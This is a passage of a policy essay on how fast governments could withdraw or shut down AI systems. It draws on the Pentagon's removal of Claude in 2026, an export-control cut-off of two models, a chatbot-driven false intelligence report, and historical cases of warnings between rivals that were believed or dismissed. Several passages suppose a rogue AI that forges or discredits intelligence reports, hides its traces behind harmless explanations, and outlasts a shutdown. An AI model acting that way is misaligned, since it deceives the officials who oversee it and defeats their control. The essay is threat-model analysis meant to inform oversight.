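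The courts caused some of the delay. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the orders against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means (Lin, 2026). The judge delayed the ruling's effect until 2 April. Davies signed a second memo, dated the same day, that restarted the 180 days and no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The timing suggests that officials rewrote the memo to comply with the ruling, although the Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's questions.

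Lin also blocked Trump's order to the civilian agencies. In September, those agencies could still get Claude for $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The government therefore seems to have complied with the court, within weeks of attacking Iran. Officials could accept the ruling because they were still able to replace Claude at the Pentagon.

Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by 11 September the Defense Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

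An emergency removal would probably take much less than 220 days, because the Pentagon was trying to replace Claude while keeping the capabilities it provided. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, although Scientific American doubted that the swap would be simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Some units could decide quickly. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* that a colonel had announced this decision on 20 March, though the Marines may not have relied on Claude yet.

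Maven had already lost one supplier in 2018, when Google left the project after its employees protested and the data company Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Both times, the Pentagon could turn to another company. A state that shut down its data centres to stop a rogue AI would have no substitute, because rival models run on the same kind of machines.

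### Two models withdrawn in a day

The June order took effect much faster. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Officials cited national security and told the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* records that the company announced the decision that day.

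The Commerce Department used export controls, which let the government require a licence before a company gives sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials had often applied them to chips and computing hardware, but never to foreigners' access to an advanced AI model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible. The government did not publish its order, and Anthropic cooperated instead of testing it in court.

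On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide.

It is unclear how much government users lost. The order did not bar American officials, but Anthropic's cut-off made no exception for them. A vetted government user would have had to wait two weeks for Mythos 5 and longer for Fable 5. The Pentagon was already replacing Claude by then, and the order named only two new models, so any older version still in use inside Maven could have kept running. We can therefore learn little from the cut-off about what an army loses when its AI stops.

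The loss to people defending computer networks is better documented. Officials cut off the models to keep attackers from using them, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that this also hurt defenders, who had no warning. Vermeer expected a similar problem in a shutdown meant to stop a rogue AI, because the shutdown could also disable the programs hunting for the AI.

| | Order against Claude | Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
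|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 February 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Reason | Dispute over permitted military uses | Fear that foreigners would misuse the models |
| Who had to act | Agencies, military units and contractors | Anthropic |
| Time allowed | Six months for the Pentagon, none for most other agencies | None |
| Time until use stopped | About seven months at the Pentagon | The same day |
| Restored | Not at the Pentagon | After 18 days |

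The June order took effect faster mainly because one company controlled access to both models and could cut it off centrally. The February order went to thousands of users, who had to find the software and then replace it. A government facing a rogue AI would want to start with the supplier, and the June order suggests that it could find a legal basis within hours. Colgan and colleagues found no similarly quick legal route for cutting a data centre's electricity.

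Export controls would still be a poor tool against a rogue AI. They restrict foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. A company with better identity checks could have obeyed the order and kept its models running. Closing customers' accounts also does not stop copies of an AI on machines the company does not control. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has only blunt tools of this kind and no trusted process for judging how dangerous a model is.

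Armies also have a reason to avoid depending on systems that a supplier can turn off, as Ukraine found when its satellite links failed. An army that learned from this would run its AI models on its own machines, where no company could turn them off. But if one of those models went out of control, the government could no longer stop it by sending the supplier a letter.

### Whether the officials believed Claude was dangerous

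The February order would reveal much more if officials had really believed that Claude threatened national security. It would then be alarming evidence that a state at war keeps a dangerous AI running because it is useful, since officials would have used a model they distrusted to plan a bombing campaign and left it for months in systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

Lin rejected that account of their motives. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her ruling that officials had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals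 court in Washington, hearing a separate case under a different rule, upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. That ruling kept Anthropic out of military contracts. The six-month phase-out is still hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage, because officials who feared it would usually stop using the software sooner.

If officials did not fear Claude, they had no reason to remove it quickly, and their patience is weak evidence of what they would do in real danger. In the earlier model, pL was close to zero, so even a small harm to military operations justified waiting. The order also isn't evidence that they were willing to make a sacrifice, because although Trump and Hegseth gave up a tool their forces were using in a dispute over the wording of a contract, they postponed the loss until they had a replacement.

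The practical obstacles carry over better, because they don't depend on anyone's motives. A frightened government would still have to trace which systems used the AI, pass instructions down several levels of command and reach contractors who might not know they were using it. Fear would shorten each step, but even if it made removal ten times as fast, the work would take 22 days. By then, an AI that halved the benefit of a shutdown every week would have reduced it by almost 90%. To act sooner, officials would have to switch off whole networks without knowing which systems were infected, and accept a larger military loss.

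In July, the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The argument served their case, but it's a reasonable description of the technology. A government that suspected one of its military models could not quickly prove it safe or unsafe, and commanders who wanted to keep it could say that nobody had shown anything wrong with it.

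### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an ordinary mistake involving AI created a real danger for the US military. During the war with Iran, a false report circulated among American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

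Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

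*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The basic sequence seems credible, but the claim about a war is one person's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest.

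None of these accounts mentions the military withdrawing the chatbot or any other AI system afterwards, though it may have done so secretly. It is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for checking AI output. An order to withdraw every system that could make the same mistake would have faced the same problem as the search for Claude, with many more products to find.

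Keeping the chatbots may have been reasonable. Officials prevented the boarding by checking the report, so they could expect better checks to catch the next mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, considers the incident more serious than the speculative disasters that preoccupy the AI industry, and stresses that the analyst was directly supervising the AI. A rogue AI would not be under such supervision, and it could keep producing false reports and adapt them to whatever checks officials introduced.

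The incident also bears on how a government would judge an enemy's request to shut down. Its analysts would have to assess the warning within hours, and many would use chatbots that search classified databases and write up the result. A chatbot could get the answer wrong by accident, as this one did. A rogue AI with access to the same systems could make a true warning look like an enemy trick, in a report whose format gave officials no reason to doubt it.

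## History: warnings from rivals that were believed or dismissed

Officials can also misjudge a true warning when no chatbot is involved. In 1941 Stalin dismissed British warnings of a German attack. In March 2024 President Putin dismissed Western warnings of terrorism, three days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. But in 2017 Russian police acted on a tip from the CIA, and Putin phoned the White House to thank the Americans.

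If a rival could send a false warning as easily as a true one, the receiver should give the warning little weight whenever the rival would gain from being believed. Whether these governments behaved that way depends on how specific each warning was, whether they could check it, what they would have lost by acting on it, and what the sender stood to gain. None of the senders was at war with the receiver, so a state would probably be more suspicious of an enemy than these governments were of their rivals.

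### Churchill's message to Stalin

In the spring of 1941 Britain was at war with Germany, while the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany and was selling it raw materials. In late March Winston Churchill read an intelligence report that three of the five German armoured divisions in Romania had set off by train for Cracow, in southern Poland, as soon as Yugoslavia joined the German side. The trains turned back after a coup in Belgrade overturned that decision. The only reason Churchill could think of for sending so many tanks to Poland was to invade the Soviet Union.

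According to his memoir *The Grand Alliance*, Churchill sent a telegram on 3 April for the British ambassador in Moscow, Sir Stafford Cripps, to give to Stalin in person. He kept it "short and cryptic" in the hope that this would make Stalin think. In it, he reported that the Germans had ordered the three divisions to move and countermanded the order after the coup, and he trusted Stalin to see the significance. He did not say that Germany planned to attack, and a sceptical reader might even have found the telegram reassuring, since the tanks had gone back.

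Stalin could not judge the evidence either, because Churchill attributed it to "a trusted agent". The catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941) records that it came from Enigma decrypts, German messages that the British had decoded. Telling Stalin this would have made the warning more convincing but put Britain's best source at risk.

The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, drafted arguments for Cripps to add. He suggested that the Soviet Union could strengthen its own position by sending material help to Turkey and Greece, and through Greece to Yugoslavia. Britain badly wanted help for those countries. Eden told Cripps not to imply that Britain needed any assistance, but the Soviet government could easily see that Britain would benefit.

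Cripps thought delivering the telegram would be a mistake, because he had just sent the Soviet government a longer letter of his own urging it to resist Germany in the Balkans. He finally passed it to the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, on 19 April, 16 days after Churchill sent it. He left out Eden's arguments because his letter had already made them. The day before delivering the telegram, he had also given Vyshinsky a paper containing a thinly veiled threat that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on.

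Churchill believed that direct contact with Stalin might have saved part of the Soviet air force. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky thinks Churchill exaggerated the episode to discredit Cripps, a political rival. The delay probably made little difference, since Stalin rejected so many other warnings.

### Why Stalin suspected a British trick

Stalin had good reasons to distrust Britain. *Review Grand Delusion* (2013), a blog post on Gorodetsky's book *Grand Delusion*, lists several: Britain had refused to commit to a defence pact, had supported Finland when the Soviet Union invaded it, and had planned to bomb the Soviet oil fields at Baku. Britain would also gain enormously if Germany had to fight the Soviet Union. In an interview published as *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson describes documents in which Soviet military intelligence called some of the warnings a British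 provocation, meant to pull the Soviet Union into war with Germany.

This suspicion was partly correct. In early April, Laurence Collier, a senior Foreign Office official, read a report that Hitler intended to attack the Soviet Union on 30 June. Collier did not believe that an attack was imminent but suggested passing the report to the Kremlin because it could "only have a good effect" for Britain. After Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland in May, the British tried to increase Soviet fears of a separate peace between Britain and Germany. In a review of *Grand Delusion*, the historian Truman Anderson calls this the best example of a consistent element of deception in Britain's approaches to Stalin (Anderson 2000).

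In the earlier model's terms, f was high, because Britain would have had a motive to warn of a German attack even if it knew of no plan for one. Although Stalin largely understood Britain's motives, he was disastrously wrong about the German threat.

Acting on a false warning could also have done great harm, because if the Soviet Union had mobilised against an attack that Hitler was not planning, it might have provoked one. Stalin told Cripps in July that even improving relations with Britain would have been "tantamount to attacking Germany". The more a response risked war with Germany, the more it looked like what Britain would want if it were lying.

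The United States, which was not yet in the war, had less to gain, but Stalin did not believe its warnings either. Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, recorded in a memorandum of 20 March 1941 that he had told the Soviet ambassador he had further evidence of a planned German attack. On 13 June Eden told the Soviet ambassador in London about German troops massing on the Soviet border, according to a list of archive documents in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. The same day, the Soviet foreign minister gave the German ambassador an advance copy of a public statement that dismissed talk of war as "a clumsy propaganda manoeuvre". Germany attacked nine days later and destroyed many hundreds of Soviet aircraft on the ground.

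### Why Soviet intelligence did not change his mind

Stalin distrusted his own spies as well as foreigners, so the spies could not correct him. Barton Whaley's *Codeword Barbarossa* lists 84 warnings of the German invasion that probably reached Soviet intelligence, according to Stine's (1974) review of the book. Another count gives 87.

Many weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose each of the 84 warnings was only 10% more likely to appear if Germany was going to attack than if it was not. If all 84 were independent, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by about 3,000, and a reader who began with a 10% belief in an attack would end above 99%. But if one source had arranged them all, they would be worth little more than one warning. Stalin seems to have discounted them for this reason. Steury (2006), reviewing *What Stalin Knew* for the CIA's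 journal, writes that once Stalin suspected a conspiracy to deceive him, he took every ambiguity as confirmation of how large it was.

Historians disagree about who was most to blame. Whaley emphasises German deception, such as the leaked story that German troops near the Soviet border were on manoeuvres for an invasion of Britain. Soviet agents could count the divisions but could not see their purpose, so the story fitted most of what they observed. *What Stalin Knew*, by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, also reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that the troops had moved east to escape British bombing, and promised on his honour not to attack. Steury notes that some readers may doubt the letters are genuine.

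Murphy considers the Soviet intelligence services good and blames Stalin. In a passage quoted by HistoryNet, the causes he lists include Stalin's "insistence on accepting German deception as truth" and his failure to see that the Western warnings were accurate and well-intentioned. Stalin's officers also learned which reports were safe to send. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939–40, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered unwelcome reports, and his career prospered.

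Gorodetsky finds the reports more ambiguous than Murphy does. On 2 June the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, gave Stalin a detailed description of the German deployments but concluded that an attack would probably follow an agreement between Germany and Britain. Someone reading this would watch London for signs of a deal instead of preparing for an attack that could come without one. Gorodetsky still blames Stalin for leaving the country unprepared, partly by obstructing generals who wanted to mobilise.

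These explanations are compatible. German deception offered an innocent reason for the troop movements, and Stalin's officers had a strong incentive to repeat it once they knew he preferred it. Murphy's description of the Western warnings as well-intentioned is harder to accept, given Collier's remark. Steury adds that Murphy treats too many reports as warnings. Some German troop movements in July 1940, for instance, may have had nothing to do with an invasion. The counts of 84 and 87 therefore partly reflect hindsight.

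The warnings also gave different dates. Hitler first planned to invade on 15 May but postponed the attack, so a report naming May could have been accurate when an agent wrote it and looked false by June. In late April the German naval attaché in Moscow reported that the British ambassador was predicting war on 22 June, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. That date was right, but Soviet officials had no way to tell it from the wrong ones.

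A rogue AI could supply a harmless explanation for the traces it left, as Germany did in 1941, and analysts afraid of their leader would be inclined to accept it.

The Soviet Union had less risky options than general mobilisation. Dispersing its aircraft to other airfields would have saved many of them and would probably have alarmed Germany much less.

### The warning before the Crocus City Hall attack

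On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings in Moscow, to include concerts", and advised Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. The United States had given Russia its information the day before. Anonymous US officials told The Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the information identified Crocus City Hall as a possible Islamic State target. Gunmen attacked the hall on 22 March.

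Three days earlier, Putin had told the leaders of the FSB security service that recent Western warnings were "outright blackmail" intended to frighten and destabilise Russian society. But the FSB had not simply ignored the American warning, so this was not a clear repeat of Stalin's mistake. The day after receiving it, the agency announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue. According to one US official, the warning had mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue. One day is a short time to find and stop a plot, though, so the FSB may already have been following the group.

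There were also precautions at Crocus. Islam Khalilov, a 15-year-old cloakroom worker, said managers had told staff about a possible attack and where to take people, and that security checks became stricter, with trained dogs. Turan's *The US informed Russia that Crocus City Hall was a possible target* claims that heavy security on 8 March made the attackers abandon a plan to strike that day. This is possible, but the article offers little evidence.

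The precautions did not last. Video of the attack showed the gunmen meeting no significant resistance. Russian media reported that specialised police arrived more than an hour after the shooting began and waited over 30 minutes before going in. Some US officials guessed that the Russian services had relaxed when nothing happened in the days after 7 March. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*, a repost of a New York Times report, says that the warning named the right venue but was imprecise about the timing. To protect the hall on 22 March, Russia would have had to keep up the extra security for two weeks after the period in the embassy's announcement ended.

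The heads of Russia's FSB and foreign intelligence service later blamed the warning for being too general, according to Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024) reports that the state news agency TASS had said much the same immediately after the attack. Nobody has published the warning, and each government had a reputation to protect. Khalilov's account supports the American version, since the venue may have tightened its security because it knew it was at particular risk. But large venues all over Moscow might have done the same after the embassy's public announcement.

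Putin had some reason to be suspicious. The United States was arming Ukraine, and its embassy told people to avoid crowds a week before a Russian presidential election. Putin told FSB officers at the same meeting that their most important work was in Ukraine, so a false alarm that kept them guarding concert halls would have helped Ukraine.

The United States also had an honest motive, because Americans in Moscow were in danger. Under its "duty to warn" policy, officials are supposed to alert other countries to such threats, and *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered it* (Asiedu and Jacobson, 2024) explains that this includes adversaries. A standing policy makes a true warning easier to believe, because the receiver already knows why a rival would help. Washington also named the venue, which US officials said was unusual with an adversary, and so risked revealing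 how it had obtained the information. That risk made the message more credible than a general warning, but it did not rule out a trick.

Putin's remark is therefore a poor guide to what the FSB believed. Leaders may mock a rival's warning in public while their security services check it. If an enemy reported a rogue AI, a government could likewise call the report blackmail while secretly searching its own networks. But it could not hide a shutdown of its data centres, so a leader who had ridiculed the warning would have to reverse himself in public to join one. The ridicule could also look justified if the AI stayed inactive for a few weeks.

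### The tip that Russia used

Russia had responded very differently in December 2017, when the CIA told Russian officials about a group planning to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places in St Petersburg. Russia's security services detained the suspects, and on 17 December Putin phoned President Trump to thank him and the CIA. According to the Kremlin's *Telephone conversation with U.S. President Donald Trump*, the CIA's information was enough to locate and detain the suspects. The White House said Russia caught them just before an attack, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Putin thanks Trump for CIA tip over bomb plot*. In 2019 Putin thanked Washington for help with another St Petersburg plot.

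Relations between the two countries were already poor in 2017, though much better than in 2024. But the warnings also differed in ways unrelated to trust. In 2017 the information led the police to particular suspects. They could investigate them to see whether the CIA was right, and arresting them ended the danger. In 2024 the police apparently had a place but no list of attackers, so they had to guard the place without knowing for how long.

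A state does not need much trust in a warning that is easy to check. Suppose that searching certain computers does a state 1 unit of harm and, if the threat is real, lowers the chance of a 1,000-unit loss by five percentage points. The search is worthwhile if officials think the threat is at least 2% likely, whereas in the earlier model they had to think it 80% likely before a state would shut down alone. An enemy's request to check a short list of infected machines would resemble the CIA's in 2017, while a request to shut down every data centre would put the receiving state in a position closer to Stalin's.

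### China's suspicion of Nvidia's chips

China and the United States have already argued over whether one of them could switch off the other's computing. The American company Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, reducing its performance to satisfy US export rules. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. It cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

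Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that they contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be dangerous for everybody, because hackers could learn to use it. That is a legitimate reason not to install one, but a company hiding a kill switch would say the same thing, and Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales to protect.

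The regulator published no evidence of a kill switch in the H20, but it had some reason for suspicion. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would have required advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. In August Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling to China. The devices could not switch anything off, but they showed that US officials were willing to interfere with exported hardware without telling the buyers.

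Chinese engineers could test many chips and still not prove that none had a hidden function, especially since software updates can change what a chip does. That uncertainty would justify some caution, but caution also suited China's industrial policy, because companies that avoided the H20 might buy Chinese chips instead. In August the authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and press reports said that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. Nvidia had said it might sell $2–5 billion of H20s in its third quarter if political problems eased, but it sold about $50 million.

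A device inside each chip that could confirm the chip was off, or turn it off, would help two states trust each other during a joint shutdown. But a government that fears such a device will refuse to buy the chips, so the states that most need a shared mechanism may be the least willing to install it. If Washington one day asked Beijing to turn off its data centres because of a rogue AI, Chinese officials might reasonably connect the request with their earlier fear that the United States wanted the power to turn them off itself.

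### Cost, checking and motive

The cases are easier to compare side by side. In the last column, the message is Nvidia's assurance and not a warning.

| | Britain to the Soviet Union, 1941 | US to Russia, 2017 | US to Russia, 2024 | Nvidia to China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific it was | Churchill named divisions but no plan; other warnings gave conflicting dates | Enough to locate the suspects | Venue named, according to US officials; timing imprecise | A flat denial of any kill switch |
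| Whether the receiver could check it | Troop numbers, but not their purpose | Yes, by investigating the suspects | Only partly | Not completely |
| Cost of wrongly believing it | Possibly a war with Germany | Some police time | Weeks of extra security | Dependence on chips that a rival could switch off |
| What a false message would gain the sender | A new ally against Germany | Very little | Public alarm, and FSB officers kept from work on Ukraine | Billions of dollars in sales |
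| Response | Dismissed | Acted on, with public thanks | Some precautions, then public dismissal | Officials discouraged purchases |

Russia acted fully on the one message that required little sacrifice, was easy to check and was of little use to a deceiver. All three conditions held in 2017 and none held in 1941, so we cannot tell from these cases which matters most. The truces to repair the power line at Zaporizhzhia fit the pattern, since both armies could see the danger and gave up little to deal with it. A wartime request for a full shutdown would meet none of the three conditions.

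A response can fall between belief and dismissal, as it did in the 2024 case. Russian officials seem to have taken the warning seriously enough to adopt a few days of precautions that caused little disruption. Under the model, that is the right response when the threat is uncertain. The precautions failed because they ended too soon.

### Warnings that nobody hears about

The record of these cases is biased toward warnings that were ignored. An ignored warning can end in a catastrophe, which historians and journalists then investigate for years. When a government heeds a warning, often nothing happens, and both sides have reasons to keep quiet. The sender wants to protect its source, and the receiver may not want to admit that it needed a rival's help. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *CIA's tip draws Putin's thanks; attack foiled, he tells Trump* (2017) notes that countries share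 intelligence all the time but that presidents rarely thank each other for it in public. RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says CIA Helped Russia Thwart Terrorist Attacks In St. Petersburg* also called the publicity unusual.

The effect on the record can be large. Suppose that rivals send each other 100 true warnings and that governments act on 80 of them and ignore 20. If the public later learns of 5% of the warnings that were acted on and 90% of those that were ignored, the record will contain 4 of the first kind and 18 of the second. A historian would conclude that governments ignore about four in five warnings from rivals, when they ignore one in five.

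The 2024 US warning to Russia may have partly succeeded by helping the FSB stop the synagogue attack. If it did, the public learned of the connection only because US officials were defending their conduct after the Crocus massacre. Similarly, in January 2024 the United States warned Iran that the Islamic State was planning attacks there. Suicide bombers then killed at least 95 people in the city of Kerman, and The Wall Street Journal later revealed the warning. If Iran had caught the bombers in time, neither government would have had much reason to mention the warning.

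False warnings are even harder to count. Historians rarely write about lies that governments correctly ignored, and a government that believed one usually prefers not to admit it. Estimating f in the model requires these cases. Collier's note is a rare record of one, because an official wrote that he disbelieved a report and wanted to send it anyway. His superiors could not have known that the report was nearly right. It dated the German attack to 30 June, eight days after it actually began.
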